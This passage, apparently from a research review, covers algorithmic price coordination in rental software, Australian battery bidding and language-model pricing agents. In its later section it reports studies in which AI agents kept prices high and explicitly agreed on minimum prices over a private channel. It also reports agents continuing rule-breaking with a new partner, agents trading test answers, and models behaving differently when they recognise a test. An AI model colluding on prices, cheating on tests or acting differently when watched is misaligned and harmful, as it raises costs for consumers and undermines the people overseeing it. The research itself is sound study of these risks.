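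Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates suggest that the average building is not full enough for the first effect to prevent coordination. The average building in their data has 194 apartments, of which about 11 are empty at 94.3 percent occupancy. If it raises its rent by 1 percent, it loses about six households. Roughly four in five of those would move to housing outside the large buildings in the data, such as houses or small buildings. The remaining one or two would be divided among competitors with about 11 empty apartments each. The effect would matter more for a particular type of apartment, such as three-bedroom units, or in a city with hardly any vacancies.

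Calder-Wang and Kim found that rents rose and occupancy fell as more neighbouring landlords used the same software. This also fits poorly with the claim that sharing occupancy data made landlords compete harder, which should have lowered rents and filled buildings. However, their data don't show whether the programs used neighbours' occupancy when recommending rents.

Doane and colleagues make a stronger case about the size of the effect. They put Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate at about 1.5 percent of rent, far below the double-digit overcharges typical of cartels. Limited capacity could help explain why the effect is so small, but even this small effect costs renters more than a billion dollars a year. Froeb and Tschantz disclose that they have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

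### How the software could have raised rents

None of this evidence shows that the software learned to coordinate. RealPage says YieldStar uses demand forecasts and statistical models of how renters respond to rents, whereas the simulated programs learn by trial and error. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the code. They use "coordination" to mean only that rents look as if landlords had maximised joint profit, and they list several ways this could have happened.

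A programmer could have set the software to maximise landlords' joint profit, although Harrington's theory suggests that a provider would usually avoid this because landlords could gain by not adopting the software. The software could also have made the kind of mistake that Wu and Zeevi describe, underestimating how readily tenants leave because many buildings raised their rents together on its recommendation.

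A small error in the software's estimate of how tenants respond to rent could account for the whole $25. Suppose a building would lose 3.26 percent of its tenants if it raised rent by 1 percent, but the software estimates 3.16 percent. With the standard markup formula and the same costs, the recommended rent would rise from about $1,773 to $1,798. An error of the same size at every building would not explain why the conduct test favours joint profit, since that result depends on which competitors are nearby. But the error would probably be largest where many neighbours used the same software, because more of their rents would move together.

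If a mistaken estimate raised the rents, they were above the competitive level without landlords coordinating in the sense of responding to each other. Renters would pay the same either way, but the remedy would be different. A provider could correct a mistaken estimate by testing rent changes at one building at a time. If the software's objective was to maximise joint profit, the provider would have to change that objective.

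### What the RealPage cases settled

Renters began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022, and the Justice Department followed in August 2024. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement in which RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when its software recommends rents and to remove features that limited rent cuts. The company may still train its models on private data that are at least 12 months old. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) writes that RealPage may not report rental data for any area smaller than a state, and that the settlement includes no financial penalties or findings of wrongdoing. Ten states had joined the department's lawsuit, but Rico (2025) reports that they were not part of the settlement.

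The renters' class action also ended without a verdict. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided which side is right, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

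The settlements changed how the software may use data, but did not establish that it had raised rents or that anyone had broken the law. Researchers could still use the change to test the software's effect on rents. If recent private data kept rents high, rents should now fall in buildings that use RealPage's software compared with similar buildings that never used it. The comparison will be hardest in California and New York, whose governors signed laws against rent-setting software a month before the Justice Department settled, because either the laws or the settlement could explain a fall in rents there.

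## Bidding software for Australian batteries

Researchers can come close to rerunning Australia's main electricity market with one bid changed. Nobody can do this with a rental market, which is why Calder-Wang and Kim had to infer landlords' costs from rents. Australia's market operator publishes every bid, and the rules that turn bids into prices are public, so a researcher can lower one battery's bid and calculate what every battery would have earned. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, a working paper by Eschenbaum (2026), does this for batteries whose owners compete but use the same bidding software.

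### How a battery earns money

A grid battery buys electricity when it is cheap, usually around midday when solar output is high, and sells it in the evening. Leitch (2026), in *Batteries start to drive up midday prices*, reports that midday prices had recently risen from about zero to between A$25 and A$30 per megawatt-hour. If a battery buys 100 megawatt-hours at A$30 each and, after losses, sells 90 at A$150 each, it earns A$10,500.

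The market sets a new price in each region every five minutes. Each battery submits a bid stack, a list of up to ten prices with the amount of power it would sell at each. The operator accepts the cheapest offers until they meet demand, and the last accepted offer sets the price that every seller receives. Suppose a battery offers 100 megawatts at $80 and another 48 at $300. If the price is $150, it sells the 100 and withholds the 48. Owners must fix the ten prices by 12:30 p.m. the day before, but they can move power between them almost until the last moment.

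Withholding power can make sense because a battery can sell its energy only once. Selling at $150 is a mistake if the price will reach $250 an hour later. The owner therefore has to revise its plan whenever the forecast changes, and each day has 288 pricing intervals. Every large battery in this market uses some form of bidding software to do this, according to WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, an industry article. Owners and their software changed bids 73 million times in 2025, up from 5.4 million in 2020, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026*.

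Eschenbaum linked 42 of 52 batteries to a software provider. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 of them and Fluence's Mosaic ran 10. Together, these two products ran about two thirds of the capacity with a known provider.

### One withheld bid

The test checks whether an owner would have earned more by withholding less. It works as follows for the battery above, which we call A.

1. Estimate what A's stored energy is worth if A keeps it. Eschenbaum's program starts at 10 p.m., when leftover energy is worth the average overnight price, and works backwards through the day, comparing the value of selling with the value of waiting. Suppose the answer is $120.
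2. Move half of the withheld power, 24 megawatts, from $300 down to the market price. Leave every other bid unchanged and clear the market again. Suppose the price falls from $150 to $147.
3. Calculate the owner's gain. Five minutes is a twelfth of an hour, so A originally earned 100 × $30 / 12 = $250 more than its energy was worth. It now earns 124 × $27 / 12 = $279, a gain of $29.
4. Calculate the loss to other owners' batteries that use the same software. If battery B is selling 220 megawatts, it loses 220 × $3 / 12 = $55.

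An owner that cared only about its own profit would have lowered the bid. The parameter λ is the weight A's bidding gives to B's profit, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as A's own). Leaving the bid at $300 makes sense only if 29 − 55λ is zero or less, so λ must be at least 0.53.

These numbers are invented, but the ratio between them is realistic. In the 708 cases where counting the other batteries' losses made the lower bid unattractive, the owners of the bidding batteries gave up $28,600 in total, and the other owners kept $54,200.

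Eschenbaum repeated the exercise for 15,882 evening cases between April 2025 and early 2026, covering 12 Tesla and 7 Fluence batteries. The test estimates λ as the value between 0 and 1 that minimizes the sum of the squared unexplained gains.

| Provider's share of battery power near the market price | Tesla: λ | Tesla: unexplained gains removed | Fluence: λ | Fluence: unexplained gains removed |
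|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |

(Power counts as near the market price if it is within one price band of it. Above 70 percent, there are too few cases with several owners.)

An estimate of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Lowering A's bid almost always costs the other batteries money, so a higher λ almost always explains more of the withheld power, and little in the calculation favors a lower one. When Eschenbaum randomly reassigned the other batteries' losses among the Tesla cases, the estimate was still 1 in more than half of the trials. Fluence's estimates are more informative because reassignment usually brought them below 0.5.

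The better evidence is that λ removed far more of the unexplained gains in the real data than in the random trials. But even in the best range, 72 percent of the unexplained gains remained, so most of the apparently unprofitable withholding has some other cause.

Eschenbaum also concludes from the jump at 30 percent that providers need a minimum share before their customers' batteries act together. A simpler reason to expect some increase is that, at small shares, software that maximises joint profit often behaves like software that maximises each owner's profit. For example, if B sold only 60 megawatts, it would lose $15 when A lowered its bid, but A would gain $29, so both kinds of software would lower the bid. This effect is gradual and the jump is steep, but the jump need not mean that the software has a different objective above 30 percent.

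### Checks on the result

Any battery selling at the time loses money when the price falls, whichever software it uses. Eschenbaum therefore replaced the batteries that shared A's software with placebo groups of other owners' batteries that used different software but were also near the market price. None of 500 placebo groups with similar numbers of batteries and similar capacity explained the withholding as well as the real group. For Fluence the difference was large: including the real group removed 9.7 percent of unexplained gains, compared with an average of 2.1 percent for the placebos. For Tesla the figures were 19.6 and 13.2 percent, so about two thirds of the improvement also appeared with batteries that did not use Tesla's software.

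The remaining third may also be partly mechanical. The placebo groups were matched only on capacity, but a battery's loss from a price drop depends on how much it is selling. If the price falls by $3 per megawatt-hour, a 200-megawatt battery loses $45 in five minutes when selling 180 megawatts, but only $15 when selling 60. Batteries with the same software tend to bid alike, so they probably sell heavily at the same times. Matching the placebos on actual sales would be a stricter test.

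Hindsight is a less serious problem. The test uses prices that the software could only forecast, so some withheld bids may have been reasonable at the time. If forecast errors explained the result, it should be strongest for bids made long before the sale. Instead, λ removed 19.8 percent of unexplained gains for Tesla and 11.2 percent for Fluence when the last change to the bid came within fifteen minutes of the sale, and almost nothing when it came more than an hour before.

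As a further check, Eschenbaum estimated the weight that owners give to their own other batteries, which should be 1. The estimate for Tesla was 1, but this is only mildly reassuring because the test produces estimates of 1 so readily. The check was uninformative for Fluence, whose customers rarely own two batteries in the same region.

Errors in the value of stored energy matter more. If A's energy were worth $134.50 instead of $120, its owner would gain nothing by lowering the bid. Eschenbaum calculated what hidden cost per megawatt-hour would explain the withholding as well as λ does. For Tesla, it was $16 in one range of shares and $59 in another, and no constant cost was enough in the other two. For Fluence, it ranged from $8 to $28. Eschenbaum considers most of these too large because refining the calculation never changed the energy values by more than $11. But that figure measures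 only the precision of the calculation, and battery wear, warranty terms or private contracts might cost an owner more.

### Design, learning or a shared error

Even if the batteries act as if they shared profits, the test cannot show why. Nobody outside the companies has seen the code. Abada and Lambin, who used Tesla's software as their motivating example, found that simulated storage programs could learn seemingly collusive behaviour, but there is no evidence that the Australian software learned it.

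A provider could have designed its software to protect all its customers' profits. Harrington's theory suggests that customers would normally gain by leaving such a provider, but here the cost might be too small for them to notice. The $28,600 comes from about a third of the eligible evening cases. Tripling it to cover all of them gives less than $100,000 over ten months across 19 batteries.

The software might also overestimate how far one battery moves the price, much like the sellers in Wu and Zeevi's model. Suppose that whenever A releases an extra 24 megawatts, another battery with the same software does too, and the price falls by $6 instead of $3. If the software attributed the whole fall to A, it would calculate that A would earn 124 × $24 / 12 = $248 after lowering its bid, less than the $250 A earns now. It would leave the bid at $300 even though it was set to maximise A's profit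 alone. The error would be largest where one provider runs many batteries, which is also where Eschenbaum found the effect.

### More information, more similar bids

On 1 July 2025, the market operator began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held, along with each battery's level from the previous trading day. Eschenbaum measured how closely pairs of batteries moved together before and after this reform. The table shows average correlations within a day, where 1 means two batteries always moved together.

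| Pair of batteries | Bid level, before | Bid level, after | Timing of bid changes, before | Timing of bid changes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same software, different regions | 0.221 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different software, same region | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.035 |

The timing of bid changes clearly became more similar among batteries with the same software. Within a region, the correlation between these batteries' bid levels stayed flat while it fell for other pairs, so their bid levels became more similar only relative to those pairs. The comparison has only three months of pre-reform data, all from autumn and early winter.

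As with pooled rent data, a shared forecast can make bids more similar even if the software maximises each owner's profit separately. In a broader sample of batteries and hours, the share of cases where a different energy bid would have earned the owner at least $1 more fell from 21.7 to 8.8 percent after the reform. Better information therefore seems to have brought bids closer to the most profitable ones for each owner, although new batteries and the change of season may also have contributed to the fall.

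The reform fits poorly with earlier advice from staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules. In a July 2024 paper, they recommended publishing only the minimum information needed, to reduce the risk of algorithmic collusion. The AEMC did not release the paper until September 2025, after the reform had begun, according to WattClarity's *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’*.

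### The cost to consumers

In the cases that support the finding, the most profitable lower bid would have reduced the regional price by a median of $1.28 and a mean of $2.70. Eschenbaum multiplied each reduction by the region's demand. For example, a $1.28 reduction in a region using 6,000 megawatts comes to $640 over five minutes. Scaled up to all evenings and a full year, the total is about $5.5 million, with $3.1 million relating to Tesla's software and $2.4 million to Fluence's.

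Eschenbaum calls this figure conservative because it changes only one battery's bid at a time, and prices would fall further if a whole group withheld less. The figure also excludes six days of extreme prices. However, energy that a battery sells at 6 p.m. is no longer available at 7 p.m., so lowering the price at 6 could raise it at 7. The calculation leaves out this possible increase and any response from competing power stations, so the true cost could be lower than $5.5 million.

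### Replies from the industry and the regulator

Neither Tesla nor Fluence appears to have replied to the study by late 2026. The closest thing to a reply is Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), which Fluence sent to the regulator in March, before the August version of the study. Fluence writes that Mosaic uses machine learning to forecast prices, then chooses the best bids within limits set by the owner, the market rules and the battery. It contrasts this with reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, and maintains that algorithmic collusion is not occurring in the market, but the submission contains no data on bids. If Fluence's description of Mosaic is accurate, the software did not learn to coordinate by trial and error, though that would not rule out a shared error in estimating price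 effects.

Fluence also disputes that the software controls the bids. Eschenbaum assumes that owners rarely override it. Fluence reports that traders often do, and cites several days of very high prices in June 2025 as examples. Eschenbaum excluded four June days because of their extreme prices, so Fluence's examples may not apply to the evenings in the test. If traders often overrode the software on ordinary evenings, it would be harder to explain why batteries with the same provider behave alike.

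In its August 2026 review, the AER found no sign of sustained market power across the market and judged most bidding broadly consistent with market conditions, but warned that automated bidding brings risks of manipulation and collusion. The regulator had earlier proposed that owners mark automated bid changes. Fluence objected that many owners would mark everything, since most bids involve some automation. A record of which software made each bid, and whether a trader overrode it, would be more useful. Eschenbaum had only indirect evidence, such as Tesla-made hardware, for 7 of the 14 batteries assigned to Tesla's software.

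## Language-model agents in simulated markets and in use

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a vast amount of text to write text. A firm can connect one to its sales data and ask it for a price. Because its training text covers discounts, price wars and cartels, it can reason about a rival's reaction in the first round, whereas a Q-learning program must first try thousands of random prices. The objection that learning would take years or even centuries at realistic repricing rates is therefore much weaker for language models. If they coordinate, margins could rise within days of adoption.

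### Two sellers with the same model

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues but had OpenAI's GPT-4 set both prices. Each round had three steps.

1. Each agent receives a prompt, which is a set of written instructions. The prompt asks it to maximise long-run profit and gives its cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits. It does not describe demand or mention that the rival is also a program.
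2. The agent also receives the notes it wrote in the previous round, because the model keeps no memory of its own between rounds.
3. The agent explains its reasoning, writes new notes and sets a price.

The researchers ran each of two prompts 21 times. Each run lasted 300 rounds, or a month at ten price changes a day. One prompt repeated that profit was the main goal, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The other encouraged the agent to consider aggressive options and stated that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Under this prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, and the profit gain was about 0.55. A manager could easily write either prompt without thinking about coordination.

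To find out why the agents kept prices up, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes. A sentence warning against a price war raised the agent's next price by about 5 percent of the monopoly margin, and a sentence recommending undercutting lowered it by about as much. This is good evidence that the notes influence prices. It is less clear how often the agents kept prices up to avoid a price war, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their original plans mentioned price wars.

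The evidence that the agents punish price cuts is weaker. For every 1.00 that its rival's price had fallen in the previous round, an agent lowered its own price by an average of 0.10 with the first prompt and 0.02 with the second. The researchers consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but such a small response would not deter a price cut. If both sellers charged 1.78 and one permanently cut its price to 1.66, the first prompt's average response would eventually bring the other seller's price down by only about 0.02. The seller that cut would earn 0.341 per round instead of 0.323. An average can hide a few harsh responses, but on these figures the agents' aversion to price wars explains the high prices better than any punishment they carried out.

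### What the agents can see

The result also depends on what the agents know about their rivals. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, repeated the two-seller experiment, changing one feature at a time. When the agents saw every past price, they charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price, as did replacing the round-by-round history with a summary.

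With both changes, and a new pricing plan only every 50 rounds, prices ended 13 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Their direction fits what Conjeaud and colleagues found for Q-learning programs, which coordinated most reliably when they could see the rival's current price. Firms that connect a language model to a commercial repricer, which tracks rivals' prices, will probably recreate the version with high prices.

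A language model can also raise prices together with a program that follows a fixed rule. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent with a program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without sales. The goods were identical, so the cheaper seller took all the customers, and the two split them if their prices were equal. From the third round on, the agent matched the program's price, so the program made a sale every round and kept raising its price. The agent followed until both reached the monopoly price in round 21.

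Other opponents brought prices down. One learning program that used the agent's past prices set its own price one or two steps below the agent's and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the agent stopped charging its high price.

Firms also differ in how far ahead they plan and how much data they have. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such differences with DeepSeek-R1.

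| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two agents told to plan far ahead | 22% |
| One told to plan far ahead, one told to think short-term | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three agents told to plan far ahead | 36% |
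| Five agents told to plan far ahead | 3% |

Most of these differences reduced prices, but a difference in model size had little effect, and the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. The rise with three sellers is harder to explain, since theory predicts that coordination becomes more difficult with each additional seller.

### Four sellers, four models

Competing firms may also buy their models from different developers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee put four sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues and let models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek set the prices. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each agent received a record of the last 20 rounds and its own short notes. Lee tested eleven combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The table covers the last 50 rounds, and a run counts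 as settled if prices changed in at most five of them.

| Sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Settled runs | Profit gain of each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 | |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 | |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 | |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | Gemini 0.88, Claude 0.95 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | Gemini 0.59, DeepSeek 0.87 |
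| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 | Gemini 0.52, GPT 0.17 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 | Claude 0.27, DeepSeek 0.39 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 | Claude 0.25, GPT −0.32 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 | GPT −0.48, DeepSeek 0.26 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | Claude 0.16, DeepSeek 0.12, Gemini 0.09, GPT −0.29 |

Claude sellers usually agreed on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds, or about a day and a half at ten price changes a day. The GPT markets had a negative profit gain because prices in 14 of their 20 runs drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, not because competition was strong. Four Gemini runs also got stuck at 3.00, the price every Gemini seller charged in the first round. On average, consumers in the all-Gemini and all-GPT markets did worse than they would have under a monopoly.

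In mixed markets, sellers that kept prices high earned less than those that priced just below them. DeepSeek sellers gained the most from mixing, with a profit gain of 0.24 among themselves and 0.87 alongside Gemini sellers. In that mix, DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and Gemini sellers charged 1.85. Because of that small difference, each DeepSeek seller earned about 0.186 per round, compared with 0.152 for each Gemini seller. Claude sellers did much worse when they faced DeepSeek, with a profit gain of 0.27 instead of 0.79. GPT sellers earned less than their rivals in every mix, and their constant price changes kept most of those markets from settling.

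It is doubtful that these high prices result from coordination. Price levels depended heavily on where the models started and when they stopped adjusting. Claude always opened at 2.50, the midpoint of the allowed range from 0 to 5. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds as sellers undercut each other, after which Claude and Gemini rarely changed theirs. From then on, when a rival undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 percent. Because sellers so rarely punished undercutting, it was profitable. In a real shop, the same models would start from the existing price rather than 2.50 or 3.00, so they might settle at quite different levels.

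The effect of mixing models is also uncertain. The average profit gain was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across same-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Lee's main test, no mix differed significantly from its same-model markets after correction for the number of comparisons. The differences between the four same-model markets are much more reliable.

### Agents that can talk to each other

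In all these markets, the agents could communicate only through their prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents also had a private channel. Each agent had the same wholesale cost and was supposed to maximise its own profit. By the third round, without being told to, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, which is price fixing rather than tacit collusion.

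When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too but doesn't report how far the prices were above cost. Sellers with the same costs and similar products would also charge the same price in a competitive market, so matching alone is weak evidence of collusion. The agreement in the private channel is much stronger evidence, although Anthropic doesn't report the number of runs or the resulting profits.

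Anthropic links the collusion to its agents' tendency to behave alike in the same situation. In another of its tests, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of software the same name. Similar behaviour could help sellers settle on one price without discussing it. But it can also destroy cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, the agents all cheated at the same time.

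Agents that work for different people are often bad at cooperating, even when everyone would benefit. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models on tasks with shared resources, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget, but no pricing. It compared a single agent serving all users with a team in which each user had their own agent. In the budget task, a team of Claude Opus 5 agents that could send messages achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the single agent. Without messages, the team achieved 7 percent.

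The larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Such inaction doesn't necessarily make price coordination unlikely. The budget task required agents to decide whose work mattered most and give up their own user's jobs, whereas sellers can keep prices high by not changing them.

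Paliskara and colleagues also found that instructions could restore much of the lost performance. When they added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. A software company that gave its customers' pricing agents a common set of instructions could probably help them cooperate too, as the one-click rule did for human sellers in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment.

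Changing partners may also be less effective at stopping collusion between language models than it was between Q-learning programs. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied a work-checking task rather than a market, and replaced one of two agents that had been breaking a rule together. While the reward for breaking the rule continued, the remaining agent and its new partner often broke it again.

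### Language models that set real prices

Some firms already use language models or other generative AI in pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace in China. Delta has said it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic ticket prices. Bichler and colleagues report that software vendors also offer designs for shop agents that prepare price changes for a person to approve. These accounts don't show whether prices rose or whether competitors used similar agents.

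Experiments with real goods have been small. In Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small shop. In Project Deal, published in April 2026, 69 Anthropic employees each had a Claude agent that listed items, bargained with the other agents and agreed sales. The employees then exchanged the goods. Project Deal is good evidence that agents can trade without human help, but it mainly tested bargaining between buyers and sellers, so it provides little evidence about whether competing sellers would keep prices high.

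There appears to be no field study of margins under language-model pricing like those of German fuel stations or American apartments. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that these deployments were too recent to have produced large-scale public data. The closest evidence concerns AI pricing in general. According to Fish and colleagues, Adams and co-authors found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted it. But growing firms may be more likely to invest in AI, and the result does not separate language models from older methods.

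Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that thousands of AI agents used a public wiki to trade answers on a timed test, so deployed agents have already cooperated without planning to, though outside pricing.

### Prompts, model versions and tests

Without field data, forecasts have to rely on simulations, whose results can change when a few words in the agents' instructions change. Even instructions with a clear economic meaning do not always have the expected effect. Fish and colleagues told their agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, which should have made price cuts more attractive. Instead, the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. The short-term agents that Keppo and colleagues tested did charge competitive prices when they faced each other. The two teams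 used different models and wording, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

Instructions not to coordinate have also had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to them. But in an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors, described by Lee, sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and a ban in the prompt did not reduce coordination, while outside enforcement did. Asking a model beforehand whether it would help sellers collude does not replace testing it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, its answer was that it would not, although agents running on GPT-4 had kept prices high in their simulated market.

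A new model version can change the result even if the prompt stays the same. When Fish and colleagues repeated their first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the profit gain was about 0.43, while GPT-4 had come close to the monopoly level. Prices were still well above the competitive level. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with as little reasoning as possible. Sellers with thousands of products may well choose such models to save money, but an airline might not.

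Some results also vary widely without any known change. Lee collected the 20 runs of each market in two batches, on consecutive days. In the market with two Gemini and two GPT sellers, the average profit gain was 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second. With eleven markets, one large difference could be due to chance, but Lee could not rule out that a provider had changed its model overnight. A firm that rents a model over the internet has the same problem, because the provider may change the model after the firm has tested it.

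A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The simulated markets are easy to recognise because many papers have used the same demand formula with a cost of 1, and those papers' results may be in the models' training text. In Lee's markets, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek mentioned collusion in 21 to 34 percent of their notes, although the prompt never mentioned it. They had recognised the kind of situation they were in, but may not have suspected an experiment.

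None of the pricing studies measured how such a suspicion affects prices. The nearest evidence comes from *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), in which models divided credits between themselves and another model. An OpenAI model gave more weight to the other model's credits when told that its actions were public. In a market, concern for a rival's profit would favour high prices, but concern about appearing to collude would favour low ones. A model that suspects a test could therefore set higher or lower prices in a simulation than it would charge real customers.

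## Using simulations to forecast what deployed agents will do

Lawyers and economists forecast the effects of pricing algorithms before anyone could measure those effects in real markets. Some forecasts came from legal or economic reasoning and others from simulations. There is now enough field evidence to check both kinds.

### Forecasts made before the field studies

The competition lawyers Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke first raised the issue in 2015. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2017) describes four ways software could keep prices high.

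| Route to high prices | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Competitors agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Prosecutors in the United States charged such a scheme among poster sellers on Amazon in 2015 |
| Competitors use the same algorithm | Evidence from apartments and batteries fits, but the cause is unclear |
| Each firm programs its software to follow rivals' price increases and punish their cuts | Partly confirmed by resetting on Amazon, and perhaps by price matching in Germany |
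| Self-learning programs arrive at high prices on their own | Confirmed only in simulations |

They were cautious about the last route, tacit collusion, which they called a possible outcome but "not necessarily the likeliest". In a 2017 note for the OECD, *Algorithmic Collusion: Problems and Counter-Measures*, they expected coordination only in concentrated markets with similar products, visible prices and high barriers to entry. But they thought that in such markets software could extend tacit collusion from two sellers to five or six, and that sellers would need only seconds to signal a price increase.

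Many economists were more sceptical. *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2020) quotes 2017 slides in which Kühn and Tadelis argue that coordination is hard without communication, even in simple games. The sceptics' reasoning, as explained in *Algorithmic Pricing* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019), is that a program that follows instructions can collude only if someone tells it which high price to aim for and how to punish a rival that undercuts it. Programmers at different firms would therefore face the same coordination problem as managers who set prices by hand.

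Schwalbe (2018), in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, added that in laboratory experiments with more than two firms, people needed to exchange information to collude. He concluded that algorithmic collusion was "not a particularly relevant competitive concern at present". The simulations available at the time supported him. According to Calvano and colleagues, those simulations had found collusion that was either partial or occurred in only about 30 percent of cases, much as in experiments with people. In Calvano and colleagues' own preliminary runs, the figure was already above 60 percent, and above 80 percent once learning was nearly complete.

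The sceptics were therefore too confident about the limits of learning programs in simulated markets. They were closer to the truth about real markets, where no study has established that programs learned to coordinate by themselves. Fuel retailers in Perth, Norway and Melbourne took years to coordinate without any known agreement, which suggests that coordination without communication is possible but hard.

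Ezrachi and Stucke's forecast about the number of sellers has some support from Amazon, where resetting strategies raised prices in markets with fewer than six serious competitors. Their forecast about speed has less support from Germany, where petrol stations became faster at following price cuts but not price increases.

Dorner (2021) argues in *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* that the literature regularly overestimates how much advances in machine learning help firms with the complex problem of forming a cartel. The field evidence so far is consistent with this. The argument is weaker for language-model agents, because they have been trained on text about price wars and cartels before they set their first price.

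### How the simulations score

The simulations made more specific predictions than the lawyers did. This table compares them with the field results.

| | Simulated learning programs | German fuel | Swedish AI stations | Amazon repricers | American apartments | Australian batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Prices rise | Up | Down | Down at first, up with resets | Up | Up |
| Who must adopt | All or most rivals | Both of two stations | No rival had AI | One resetting seller is enough if its rival undercuts | Neighbours with the same program | Owners with the same provider |
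| Time needed | Years, or months with prior training | About a year | Trial too short | Rivals follow resets within a day | Not measured | Not measured |
| Size | Margin over 60% wider with two sellers | Margin up 15% on average, roughly 30–40% if both adopt | Margin down 11 öre per litre | Price down 5% at switch-on, up 11.4% with resets | Rent up 1.4% | About $5.5 million a year |
| Mechanism | Learned response to price cuts | Faster response to cuts, cause unknown | No sign of coordination | Rules chosen by people | Unknown, fits joint profit | Unknown, partly fits joint profit |

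Simulations correctly predict the direction of price changes in three of the five cases, and on Amazon once sellers use resets. These matches are weaker support than they look, because fixed rules, shared information and mistaken estimates could also raise prices.

The predictions about size are too high. Summaries of the published German study put the rise in two-station markets at between 28 percent, the figure Bichler and colleagues give, and almost 40 percent. For apartments, the estimated $25 a month widens the landlord's markup by only about 5 percent. (A building that loses 3.3 percent of its tenants for each 1 percent rise in rent has a markup of roughly $540.)

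The size of a simulated effect depends on the settings the researcher chose, so it would be unfair to judge the simulations mainly on size. For this reason, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates competition between AI developers, does not present its own magnitudes as claims about real markets. *MiniCorp* (2026), a simulated company for training business agents, prioritizes getting the direction, pattern and timing of market responses right. The pricing simulations do poorly by this standard, because their timing and mechanism have the least support. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* puts the German timescale at a couple of years, similar to that of human coordination in Perth. At the German rate of nine price changes a day, the simulated programs would need far longer.

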